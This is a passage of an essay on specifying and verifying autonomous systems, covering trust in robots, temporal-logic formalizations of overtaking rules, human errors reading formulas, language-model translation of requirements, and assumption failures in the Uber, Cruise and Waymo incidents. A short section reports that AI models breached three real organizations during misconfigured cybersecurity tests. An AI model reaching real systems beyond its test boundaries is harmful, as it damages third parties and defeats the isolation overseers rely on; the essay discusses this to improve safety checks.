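The opposing view is that trust is a fact about people, and engineers should specify only what makes a system trustworthy. A patient's trust may depend on a news story or a bad night's sleep, and no controller can control either. A target for trust could also reward making a robot likeable over making it safe. On this view, if the robot is reliable and people can see how it performs, their trust will adjust.

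Abeywickrama and colleagues observe that people's trust also depends on whether the team and organization behind a system seem responsible, which no robot's software can determine. But they argue that a loss of trust might require a change in the robot's behavior even if it was perfectly safe. Jackson's distinction supports the second point. A requirement concerns the world, so a safe robot fails to meet the hospital's requirement if patients injure themselves jumping away from it.

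Experiments show that people's trust in a system often doesn't match its reliability. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot lead people to a meeting room, guiding half of them badly. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 participants, including those who had just seen the robot fail, followed its directions instead of leaving the way they had come in. In small follow-up trials, most people still didn't leave the way they had entered, even when the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit.

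A more recent example is *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024). Participants identified targets as enemies or civilians in a simulated drone mission, then heard a robot's opinion. The robot disagreed at random, so its disagreement carried no information. Participants still reversed their decisions in most cases where it disagreed, and their accuracy fell substantially.

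People can also trust a system too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched a forecasting program make mistakes were less likely to use it, even when it had outperformed the human alternative. Showing people how a system performs therefore doesn't ensure that they will rely on it appropriately.

Explanations don't reliably correct the problem either. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people an AI system's recommendations with and without explanations. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. The system would have met a specification that required it to explain itself, even though people relied more on its mistakes.

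These results are evidence against leaving trust out of the specification, and stronger evidence against requiring it to be high. If following the robot's directions is a fair measure of trust, the evacuation robot in the main experiment would have satisfied □(trust ≥ 0.7) even with people who had just seen it guide them badly. However, most of the participants had only a short time with an unfamiliar machine, and a nurse who works with the same robot for a year may learn when to ignore it.

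The more promising requirement specifies what the robot does when people's reliance on it is likely to be misplaced. For the evacuation robot, engineers could write a SLEEC rule that it must guide people to the exit when the alarm sounds, unless its navigation has failed that day. In that case, it must switch off its guidance lights and direct people to the marked exits. Engineers can verify that the robot obeys this rule, but they would need another evacuation experiment to find out whether people follow its directions.

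## Does the written specification say what people meant?

Engineers can prove that the evacuation robot obeys its rule, but the proof is of little use if the rule doesn't match what its writers intended. Supporters of top-down specification think engineers can usually capture people's intent with enough care and the right tools. Supporters of learning specifications from examples, or of revising them during operation, think engineers usually can't, because much of what people want becomes clear only when they see what a system does. Traffic law is a good test because its rules are already written down and several groups of researchers have tried to turn them into logic.

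### Turning an overtaking rule into a formula

Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code, in the chapter *Using the road (159 to 203)*, tells drivers who have overtaken to move back to the left "as soon as you can but do not cut in". To write this as a formula, an engineer might use three signals:

- *out* is true while any part of the car is over the center line.
- *return* is true at the moment the car starts to move back to the left.
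- g is the distance in meters from the back of the car to the front of the vehicle it is overtaking. It is negative until the car has completely passed.

A first attempt is

□(return → g ≥ 20) ∧ □((out ∧ g ≥ 20) → ◇[0,4] ¬out)

The first half forbids the car to start moving back until it is 20 meters ahead. The second half requires it to be fully back in its lane within four seconds of getting that far ahead. The engineer had to invent most of this:

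| Choice | Value in the formula | Wording of the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap before moving back | 20 meters | "do not cut in" |
| Longest time to move back | 4 seconds | "as soon as you can" |
| When the car counts as out of its lane | When any part is over the line | Nothing |
| Whether the gap depends on speed | No | Nothing |

The last choice is doubtful because a vehicle covers 20 meters in 1.3 seconds at 15 meters per second, but in only 0.7 seconds at 30 meters per second.

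The formula also gets an important case wrong. Suppose the car pulls out, an oncoming vehicle appears, and the driver needs to brake and drop back behind the vehicle in front. At that point g is negative, so the formula forbids the car to return to its lane and leaves it facing the oncoming vehicle. Harper, Chance and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking*, analyzed a video in which a driver had to abandon an overtake in this way after a dip and a bend had hidden an oncoming vehicle.

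If the engineer applied the 20-meter limit only when g is above zero, the specification would permit the car to steer into the vehicle beside it, because g is also negative while the two are side by side. The exception has to cover only a car that is entirely behind the other vehicle.

The second half of the formula needs work too. If two trucks are traveling 30 meters apart, a 4.5-meter car that is 20 meters ahead of the first is only 5.5 meters behind the second. The formula still requires the car to be back in its lane within four seconds.

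### How researchers have filled the gaps

Harper and colleagues developed a procedure for turning the Highway Code into automatic checks. They split a rule into clauses, rewrite each clause as a question about what an observer could measure, and write that question as a database query. One rule can easily need five to ten checks.

Harper and colleagues often had to supply a number that the rules left out. Rule 163 tells drivers not to get too close to the vehicle they intend to overtake, but it doesn't give a distance. The researchers chose the distance a driver needs to react and brake to a stop, which is about 71 meters at 60 miles per hour by their formula. A driver who pulls out from the usual two-second following distance, about 54 meters at that speed, would fail the check.

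Other clauses, such as the advice not to assume there is room to follow another overtaking vehicle, concern the driver's thinking. An observer can't check this unless the car reports its reasoning. For the clause about cutting in, the researchers measured distances in the video but did not finish the check.

Rule 162 says that the road must be "sufficiently clear ahead" before a driver overtakes. How much clear road a car needs depends on how briskly it overtakes, so Harper and colleagues defined three driving styles and calculated the distance for each. They then simulated the same overtake three times, starting the oncoming vehicle in a different place each time:

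| What happened | Distance to the oncoming vehicle at the start | Relaxed style | Nominal style | Aggressive style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cars passed safely | 76 m | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The cars came within 1 meter of colliding | 58 m | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| The cars collided head-on | 36 m | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The overtaking car drove identically in all three runs. The relaxed check failed a safe overtake, and the aggressive check passed a near miss. The nominal check was right each time, but it was the one that matched how the researchers had programmed the car. A tester who didn't know the car's plans would have to guess which check to apply.

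Germany's traffic code contains nearly the same instruction, and researchers have interpreted it in two ways. According to Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, an earlier formalization took "as soon as possible" to mean when the car can keep a safe distance from the vehicle that will be behind it. Their own version only forbids the car to return before then, so a car that stays in the passing lane for 100 kilometers satisfies it. Germany's separate rule about keeping right would forbid that, but they left that rule for later work.

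The German code also requires a "substantially higher" speed when overtaking. Courts have set the difference at 10 km/h for trucks, and Esterle and colleagues used the same figure for cars because they had no other figure. They also found a contradiction in the law. Where a lane ends, drivers must let others merge in turn, but traffic on the main road also has the right of way, and the code doesn't specify which rule is the exception. Supporters of writing formal specifications first can fairly count this as a success, since lawmakers can now fix the contradiction.

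Other researchers have chosen different languages. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes a version of Queensland's overtaking rules in defeasible deontic logic, in which an exception can override a general rule. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) combines a logic of positions on the road with timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, partly to find rules that conflict. *TR2MTL* (2024) uses metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to LTL. These languages make it easier to express exceptions, positions or time limits, but somebody still has to decide what distance counts as cutting in.

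One way to test such a decision is to apply the formula to recorded traffic. Esterle and colleagues did this with recordings from Germany and China, and the results helped them correct some of their definitions. Under the final definitions, about a quarter of lane changes broke the rule requiring a safe distance to the vehicle behind. They note that a violation rate close to 100 percent would probably indicate a mistake in the formula. A rate of 25 percent is harder to interpret, because it could mean many drivers cut in or that the formula is stricter than the law.

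### Four automatic checks

Computers can find some mistakes in a specification before anyone builds the system. Rozier describes four kinds of check:

- **Satisfiability** asks whether any run at all could make the formula true.
- **Vacuity** asks whether part of the formula makes no difference to the result.
- **Realizability** asks whether some system could satisfy the formula whatever the environment does, as in the game that synthesis programs play.
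- **Coverage** asks whether the specification says anything about each part of the system's behavior.

Each of these faulty specifications for the corridor robot fails one of the checks:

| Check | Faulty formula | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | ◇near ∧ □(near → ○slow) ∧ □(near → ○¬slow) | Somebody must come near, and then the robot must be both slow and not slow |
| Vacuity | □(near → ○slow), with *near* set to 3 millimeters | If nobody in the model ever gets that close, the rule never applies |
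| Realizability | □(slow ↔ ○near) | The robot must be slow exactly when a person will be near at the next step, which it can't know |
| Coverage | □(near → ○slow) for a robot that also has an arm | The arm may do anything |

The checks overlap. Without ◇near, the first formula is satisfiable, but only by runs in which nobody ever comes near the robot. Rozier recommends also checking whether the negation of each formula is satisfiable. If it isn't, the formula is true of every run, so it rules nothing out. For example, □(near → ◇near) is always true because "eventually" includes the present.

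Some of the checks are difficult. Researchers have defined coverage in several ways, and each definition has to be measured differently. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) describes efficient consistency checking for a whole set of STL requirements as an important open problem.

Even a specification that passes all four checks can be badly wrong. Suppose an engineer accidentally writes

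□(near → ○¬slow)

People want the robot to slow down when a person is near, but this formula requires it to go fast. The formula still passes all four checks: some runs satisfy it, a robot can easily comply with it, its condition about people matters, and it covers the same behavior as the correct rule. The checks compare the formula with itself or with a model of the system, and neither contains the information that people want the robot to slow down, which only a person can supply.

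### How well people write and read formulas

People are not very reliable at this either. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the research for *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after two of them attended a talk where a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They gave short translation exercises to students in an applied logic course and to researchers who had used LTL before, most of whom worked in formal methods.

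| Group | Wrong answers, LTL to English | Wrong answers, English to LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always". Without it, the corridor robot's rule would be near → ○slow, which applies only at the first step. When reading formulas, many students thought that "p until q" could be true even if q never happened. On that reading, a robot told to wait until the corridor is clear would be allowed to wait forever.

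Another common mistake was to write □red U ¬red for a light that must be on for a while and then go off. Even specialists can misread a formula this short. Greenman and colleagues, writing about misunderstandings of LTL, call it unsatisfiable, but it is true if the light is off at the start, because "until" then doesn't require the first part to hold.

However, the participants had no tools for testing what their formulas meant, and engineers on a real project would probably do better. Some of the errors also came from ambiguous English. "Blue will turn on" could mean that the light must be on at some point or must change from off to on, and the researchers labeled 18 of the first group's answers as reasonable but unintended readings. This supports both sides of the disagreement. Careful wording can remove such an ambiguity, but only after somebody notices it.

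Validation is harder than translating one formula, because the reader has to consider everything a specification permits. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL* (short for "Surprisingly Tricky Logic"), tested this with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. The participants saw starting positions for a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification for the blue team's moves. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game, some of those plans could lose, or no plan could meet it. Each person judged 30 cases and was paid extra for correct answers.

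The average score was 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent. Participants were biased toward that answer. They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

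People who knew formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Participants preferred English specifications to formulas, but the English versions did not measurably improve their accuracy. The game was new to everyone, so an engineer who has worked on one robot for years might do better. Still, people were worst at detecting specifications that permit failure, and detecting those is the main purpose of validation.

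Writers can make formulas easier to read. At the 2025 seminar on specification engineering, Shahar Maoz described an experiment with 181 participants in which removing negations and using fewer operators were among the changes that helped most. Clearer formulas may reduce mistakes, but writers still have to decide what "cut in" means.

Preparing and validating specifications takes time. Rozier reports that in one study of an automated air traffic control system, the team spent more than 100 person-hours preparing the models and specifications and less than 10 hours of computing time checking them. For the larger study with 1,620 pairs of models and specifications, preparation for all the analyses, including validation and fault trees, took more than 2,000 person-hours. These figures don't separate the time spent on formulas from the time spent on models. Validation can also take up much of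 a formal model. At the 2025 seminar, Pamela Zave said that 62 percent of the code in her model of network architecture was there only for validation.

### Structured English

Some of these mistakes are harder to make in FRET (Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool), the restricted-English tool from NASA's drone project. Each requirement is a sentence with fixed parts. They state when the requirement is in force, what triggers it, which component must respond, how soon, and with what result. For the corridor robot, an engineer might write:

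> When near, the robot shall at the next timepoint satisfy slow.

FRET turns this sentence into temporal logic and adds the "always" that many of Greenman's students forgot. Engineers still need to check its diagrams, because a condition that begins with "when" takes effect only at the moment it becomes true. If a patient walks beside the robot for a minute, the sentence requires the robot to be slow only at the step after the patient arrives, whereas the formula □(near → ○slow) requires it to stay slow for the whole minute.

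An operator's name can affect how well people understand it. One of the languages in the Greenman study called LTL's "next" operator "after", and students misunderstood it. The researchers renamed it "next_state", and their data suggest that this helped.

Restricted English can also hide differences between meanings of the same word. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) translates the Highway Code's rules on junctions into Logical English, a language that looks like ordinary English but can be run by a computer. In this translation, "can" means "has permission to", as it often does in the Code. That definition would not work for Rule 163, which tells drivers to move back "as soon as you can", because they need room as well as permission.

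### Translation by language models

Engineers can also use a language model to translate ordinary English into a formula. *Enhancing Transformation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic Using LLMs* (2025) does this using external knowledge, and *TR2MTL* does it for traffic rules. The paper on STL satisfiability warns that people must supervise such translations closely, because language models make errors and invent content. But Siu's experiment suggests that people who only read the formulas will miss many of the errors, especially if the model's translations are usually correct.

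The measured accuracy of a translation also depends on how researchers score it. The simplest method compares the text of the translated formula with that of a formula written by an expert. But as with the different versions of the slowing rule, formulas that look different can mean the same thing, and a small change in the text can alter the meaning.

A better method is to have a program check whether the two formulas are logically equivalent, as Greenman and colleagues did for most of their students' answers. However, this measures only agreement with the expert. If the expert chose a 20-meter gap for Rule 163 and the language model chose 25, the model's answer would be marked wrong, although the Code supports neither number.

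Researchers can compare a formula's verdicts on recorded behavior with people's judgments, so they don't have to rely on one expert's formula. Suppose people watch traffic recordings and identify 100 cases of cutting in. A formula flags 80 cases, and 60 of them are among those 100. Its precision is 60 out of 80, or 75 percent, and its recall is 60 out of 100, or 60 percent. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses these two measures on recorded vehicles to evaluate handwritten formulas for dangerous traffic situations. The same test would work for formulas written by a language model.

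At the 2025 seminar whose report Chechik and colleagues edited, Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed questioned whether producing a specification is translation at all, since the original requirements may not contain the necessary information. He compared people with AI agents on the task of designing adaptable search-and-rescue drones. The agents produced documents with correct syntax, but they fixed details too early, let the meanings of terms change, and built later steps on earlier mistakes. Castillo-Effen called the results "specifictions" because they looked like specifications but did not function as specifications. The people reformulated the problem several times and settled what they meant before formalizing it.

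These preliminary results come from one talk, and the seminar report gives no error rates, so they don't show how often language models fail. Newer models may also keep track of meanings better. But if a requirement doesn't specify a minimum distance, even a better model can't extract one from it. The model should prompt the user for the number, or at least mark it as a guess.

The seminar's working group on language models recommended using the models to propose and explain formulas, and to offer several readings of an ambiguous requirement for people to choose from. It rejected using them for verification itself. The group warned that if the same model writes both the software and its specification, the two may share a mistake. A second group recommended language models as assistants for experts in the field but opposed giving them to non-experts, who can't judge the output.

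### Letting people judge behavior

The people who asked for a system may find it easier to judge what a formula permits than to read the formula. Siu and colleagues recommend showing example runs alongside a specification, and suggest asking people to choose between several specifications, which might counter the tendency to approve whatever they see. Examples may not help, though. Alcino Cunha told the seminar about a large study of students learning to write specifications. Their immediate performance improved only when they were shown exactly where their error was, and graphical counterexamples did not help. But those students had to repair a formula, while a nurse judging example runs would only have to say whether the robot behaved acceptably.

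A blind trial could test how well specifications capture intent:

1. Nurses, patients and managers describe in ordinary English what they want a hospital robot to do.
2. Several teams turn the description into formal specifications without consulting each other. Some write by hand, some use structured English or language models, and some mine formulas from labeled runs.
3. A program generates runs that each specification permits and runs that it forbids, including runs on which the specifications disagree.
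4. The people who described the robot watch the runs as animations and say which are acceptable, without knowing what any specification says about them.

The main result would be the share of permitted runs that people reject, since verification would miss these failures. The share of forbidden runs that people accept would show how often a specification is needlessly strict. If people accept all of 100 randomly chosen permitted runs, the true rejection rate is probably below 3 percent. But random runs may not include a case like the oncoming vehicle, so the program must also search for unusual runs.

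If handwritten specifications agreed with people's judgments after one or two corrections, that would be strong evidence for writing the specification first. If people still rejected runs that the specification permitted after many corrections, that would favor learning from examples or revising the specification during use. I expect early agreement for braking and continued rejections for politeness. Nurses and patients might also disagree about the same run. No formula could then match what everyone meant, and the hospital would have to decide whose judgment the robot should follow.

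## Does the real environment stay within the assumptions?

Even if everyone at the hospital agrees on what the robot should do, the proof that it will do it depends on assumptions about the corridor. Wide assumptions allow for more situations, so they are more likely to hold, but engineers can prove less from them. Supporters of top-down specification and declared domains think engineers can usually find assumptions wide enough to hold in use and narrow enough to prove something useful. Supporters of runtime checking think situations that nobody allowed for will keep arising on streets and in hospitals.

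The corridor robot shows what wider assumptions cost. Its safety argument assumed that people move at no more than 1.5 meters per second and that the scanner detects them 1.6 meters away. With the same brakes and response time, wider assumptions lower the robot's highest safe speed:

| Fastest person | Nearest point where someone may appear | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 1.6 m | 1 m/s (its top speed) |
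| 3 m/s | 1.6 m | 0.72 m/s |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.5 m | 0.37 m/s |
| 3 m/s | 0.5 m | 0.12 m/s |
| 3 m/s | 0.3 m | 0 |

At 0.12 meters per second, the robot needs about 14 minutes to travel 100 meters. In the last row, a running child reaches the robot before its brakes respond, so only a parked robot is safe. The calculation can't show which row describes a real hospital. Accident investigations, several of them by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), provide some evidence about how assumptions fail on real roads.

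### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian away from a crosswalk

In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The relevant requirement was not to hit pedestrians. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber allowed testing in the area by day or night, but only on mapped routes, at speeds up to 45 mph, and without heavy rain or snow. The car was traveling at about 44 mph on a dry road along a mapped route. A monitor that checked only these conditions would have detected no violation.

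The missing condition concerned people's behavior. The software predicted an object's path partly from a goal it assigned to that type of object, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so to predict that one would cross, it had to keep recognizing the person as a pedestrian and track their movement. In this case, it never recognized the pedestrian as one. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded its record of her movement at each switch. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians."

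Uber also assumed that the person in the driver's seat would watch the road and brake in an emergency. She was streaming a video on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) names her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react. But research had already shown that people are very poor at watching automation for failures, especially when it rarely fails.

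A wider assumption could have prevented the crash. Uber later changed the software so that it could predict pedestrians crossing anywhere and keep an object's movement history after reclassifying it. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman.

A monitor could also have helped. The car already had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. Uber later added a system that sounds a chime if the operator looks away for several seconds.

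A graded requirement, such as one to reduce the speed of an unavoidable impact, might have made the crash less severe. The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it suppressed braking for one second in case of a false alarm. After that, it would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision. When it detected the emergency, the car was traveling at 44 mph and had about 24 meters left, but it needed about 28 to stop at its braking limit of 7 m/s². Braking at that limit immediately would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17. The real reduction would have been smaller because the design also limited how quickly braking could increase. After Uber removed the one-second delay, it reported no increase in hard braking caused by false alarms.

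### San Francisco, 2023: pulling over with a person underneath

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car was required to minimize safety risks and other disruption as far as possible after a collision. The software chose between pulling over and staying still according to the kind of collision. It mistook this one for a side impact and pulled over. Pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car, and the software moved the car without establishing that. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout.

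This fallback behavior was supposed to make the car safer. The car was trying to reach a stop called a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the name doesn't guarantee that the risk is as low as possible.

Investigators disagree about how much the car could have foreseen. The engineering firm Exponent concluded that it could not have predicted the accident, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Koopman draws a different conclusion from the technical report's data:

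| Time before the taxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.9 to 5.3 s | She crosses the taxi's lane while it accelerates from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| 4.8 s | The taxi's predictions for her and the other car are consistent with a collision, but it doesn't consider that they might collide |
| 2.9 s | The other car hits her in view of the taxi's camera |
| 0.78 s | She enters the taxi's lane; braking now would avoid contact |
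| 0.25 s | The taxi commands braking and steering |

Even if the first collision was unforeseeable, the taxi had evidence of it for almost three seconds. California also requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, so the taxi may have broken a traffic rule before anyone hit her.

A wider assumption would allow that someone may be trapped after any collision. Let *hit* become true at a collision and stay true until a person confirms that nobody is trapped. The specification could then include

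□((hit ∧ stopped) → ○stopped)

This keeps the stopped car in place until somebody has checked. The car may then block a lane after a minor bump, and San Francisco officials were already in dispute with Cruise over cars that obstructed traffic and emergency crews. But the delay might have been short in this case, because remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and one reported seeing the pedestrian on the hood.

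A monitor meant for a different problem did shorten the dragging. When a wheel spun against the woman's legs, the software detected the abnormal motion and slowed the car to a stop. Luu, summarizing the investigation by Cruise's outside lawyers, reports that the car could otherwise have moved as far as 100 feet. A monitor designed for this danger could check whether the car had lost track of a pedestrian just before an impact.

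A graded requirement would have helped less. Cruise could have ranked preventing injury above clearing the lane, but this ranking would not have changed the car's behavior while the software detected no risk of injury in pulling over. Cruise recalled 950 copies of the software and said the updated version would have kept the car still in the same situation.

### Austin, 2025–26: passing stopped school buses

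Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and to remain stopped. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has repeatedly had trouble doing this in Austin. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. The Austin school district then documented 19 illegal passings.

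Software changes did not stop Waymo vehicles from illegally passing school buses in Austin. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Waymo said it had updated the software by November 17 and that the changes had "meaningfully improved" performance. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* cites a November 20 letter in which the school district reported five more incidents that month, although some may have happened before the update was complete. In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. More passings followed in January, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports another on March 25, 2026.

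An assumption can fail even when the surroundings behave as expected. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a January 12 incident in which an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. The car sent a remote assistant a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past.

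Waymo's system depended on the assistant's answer being correct. Under a wider assumption that allowed for a wrong answer, the car would wait until a second person agreed or its own cameras detected the stop arms folding away. It would sometimes wait unnecessarily behind a parked bus, but this is a small drawback. A monitor that detects uncertainty was not enough here, because the car had detected that it needed help and then received bad advice. A probabilistic requirement could help regulators judge the whole fleet, but it would not have specified what this car should do.

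Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo's chief safety officer said that none of the incidents involved a collision and that he was confident the company's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. That may be true, but testing it requires knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published its preliminary account in March 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

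### Anthropic's misconfigured tests, 2026

In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured cybersecurity tests had let three of its models breach three real organizations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The tests relied on the false assumption that the models' actions could not affect real systems. Checking each test's isolation beforehand and monitoring it throughout could have revealed the mistake.

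### Four kinds of failed assumption

These cases involve different kinds of failure, which need different repairs:

| What went wrong | Example | Most useful repair |
|---|---|---|
| The assumption was false from the start | Uber's operators would stay attentive; Anthropic's tests were isolated | Test the assumption before relying on it |
| The assumption became false | Nobody was under the Cruise taxi until the crash | Check it again after events that could change it |
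| The assumption was true, but someone or something misperceived the situation | The school bus showed its signals as the law requires, but the assistant answered "No" | Use independent evidence, and stay stopped if it conflicts |
| Nobody wrote the assumption down | Pedestrians would cross only at crosswalks | Search for hazards, and investigate harm that no listed assumption explains |

One accident can involve several kinds of failed assumption. In San Francisco, the area under the car stopped being clear, and the car did not detect this. In Tempe, the unwritten assumption mattered partly because the software kept misclassifying the woman.

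The distinction affects how much a wider assumption can help. Assuming that pedestrians may cross anywhere repairs the omission in Tempe, but assuming that school buses may stop anywhere would not have helped in Austin, where the car had already stopped for one. A wider assumption has to cover errors by sensors and remote staff as well as the behavior of traffic.

### Searching for unknown hazards

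ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers harm that a vehicle can cause even when no part of it has broken. Both crashes fit this description. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and Koopman notes that the technical investigation of the Cruise crash identified no hardware or software failure. The standard calls the weaknesses behind such harm functional insufficiencies and the circumstances that expose them triggering conditions.

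The road-vehicle safety standard ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers first analyze the system's intended behavior to find possible hazards and triggering conditions. They change the design or restrict its use, then test the hazardous situations they know about. They look for unknown ones through varied tests and driving, and keep watching for them after release. They aim to make the remaining risk acceptably small, because no analysis can show that every hazardous situation has been found.

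Before the Tempe crash, Uber's cars had traveled the route about 50,000 times. Operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed outside crosswalks, and their training covered this. Uber knew that pedestrians did this, but its software had no provision for it. A hazard analysis that compared the operators' training with the software's assumptions could have exposed the gap.

The sequence of events in San Francisco was much rarer. Cruise staff described the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". But engineers could have found the danger in pulling over without imagining that sequence, by asking who might be hurt if the car moved after a collision. An obvious answer is a person underneath it.

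Austin's school buses were also a known condition, covered by a rule in state law. These cases support the view that better analysis could prevent many failures, but they don't show that it could prevent most. Three prominent cases aren't a representative sample, and a triggering condition looks more obvious when investigators work backward from an accident.

Driving more miles is a slow way to find the rest. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury from the same software problem could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. According to Luu, the October crash caused the first pedestrian injury in more than 5 million miles of Cruise's driving. If such collisions happen independently at a constant rate, the chance of seeing at least one in m miles, with an average of M miles between them, is

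1 − e^(−m/M)

In 5 million miles, Cruise would have had a 39 percent chance of seeing one at the more frequent rate and a 5 percent chance at the less frequent rate. For a 95 percent chance, it would have needed about 30 million to 300 million miles.

A declared domain doesn't remove this difficulty, even if engineers derive it from data, as Christensen and colleagues do. If nobody records whether a person is under the car, the domain can't exclude that danger.

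### How often assumptions fail in use

Public figures are too incomplete to settle the disagreement. Cruise's estimate comes closest to measuring how often an assumption fails, but it covers only one defect and only collisions that could cause serious injury, so it leaves out occasions when the assumption failed and nobody was hurt. Cruise calculated it from past driving data and simulations over about three weeks, and the high end of the estimate is ten times the low end.

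At 30 mph, the estimated 10 million to 100 million miles is about 330,000 to 3.3 million hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that society would demand no more than one fatal accident per billion hours. The two figures measure different outcomes, but this single defect could put someone at risk of serious injury 300 to 3,000 times as often as that limit allows fatal accidents.

The district counted 19 times that Waymo's cars passed stopped buses in Austin, but the rate is unknown because the record doesn't include how many stopped buses the cars encountered. Nineteen passings would be 19 percent of 100 encounters but 0.19 percent of 10,000. The count may also be too low, because it includes only passings that a bus camera or a witness saw.

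A useful public log would record the following for each system:

- **Exposure:** the hours and miles driven, and the number of relevant encounters, such as stopped school buses.
- **Assumption violations:** each time a listed assumption failed, whether or not anyone was harmed.
- **Detection:** whether the system noticed the failure, and how long it took.
- **Unexplained failures:** each time the system violated a requirement although every listed assumption appeared to hold and the software met its specification.

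The unexplained failures are essential because a monitor can't count violations of an unwritten assumption. Independent investigators would also need access to the original recordings. Luu notes that a paralegal submitted Cruise's ten-day accident report to NHTSA without mentioning the dragging, because nobody had told the paralegal to add it.

With enough data, engineers could estimate the chance that the next violation of an assumption will be of a new kind. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of violations. If a fleet records 120 violations in a year, and 18 kinds occur only once, the chance is about 18 out of 120, or 15 percent. This assumes that conditions stay similar, so engineers would have to repeat the calculation when the fleet enters a new city or the software changes.

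If violations became very rare and very few of them were of new kinds, while the cars remained useful, that would be strong evidence that assumptions can be wide enough. If new kinds kept appearing at a steady rate after years on the same streets, that would strengthen the case for monitoring and revision. The same records could replace engineers' guesses about how common each condition is in Wiesbrock's probabilistic domains. Regulators could start with school buses, because the requirement is clear, the buses already carry cameras, and both human drivers and automated cars can be counted.

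## Does meeting a specification justify relying on the system?

Suppose nurses and patients approve of everything the corridor robot's specification permits, and a year of records shows that the specification's assumptions usually hold. The hospital still has to decide whether to let the robot drive among patients. It could rely on the robot because engineers have shown that it meets its specification, or it could judge the robot by how many people such robots have hurt, whatever their software was supposed to do. Many safety standards call for a written argument that uses both kinds of evidence.

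Abeywickrama and colleagues call autonomous systems trustworthy when their design, engineering and operation produce good outcomes and reduce harmful ones. By that definition, meeting a specification matters only as evidence about outcomes. But a new robot has not produced any outcomes yet, so something other than outcomes has to justify its first delivery.

### An assurance case for the corridor robot

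An assurance case starts with a claim about the whole system and breaks it into smaller claims until engineers can support each one with evidence. It also states the context in which the claim applies. For the corridor robot, the main claim might be that the robot is acceptably safe when delivering medicine along the east corridor. The context would be that no doors open onto the route, the robot works only from 9 to 5, and the hospital accepts at most one collision per million encounters with people.

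| Smaller claim | Evidence | Where doubt enters |
|---|---|---|
| If the assumptions hold, a robot that meets the specification stops before contact | The proof from stopping distances | The list of assumptions may be incomplete |
| The robot meets the specification | Model checking and braking tests | The model may leave out a delay in the real machine |
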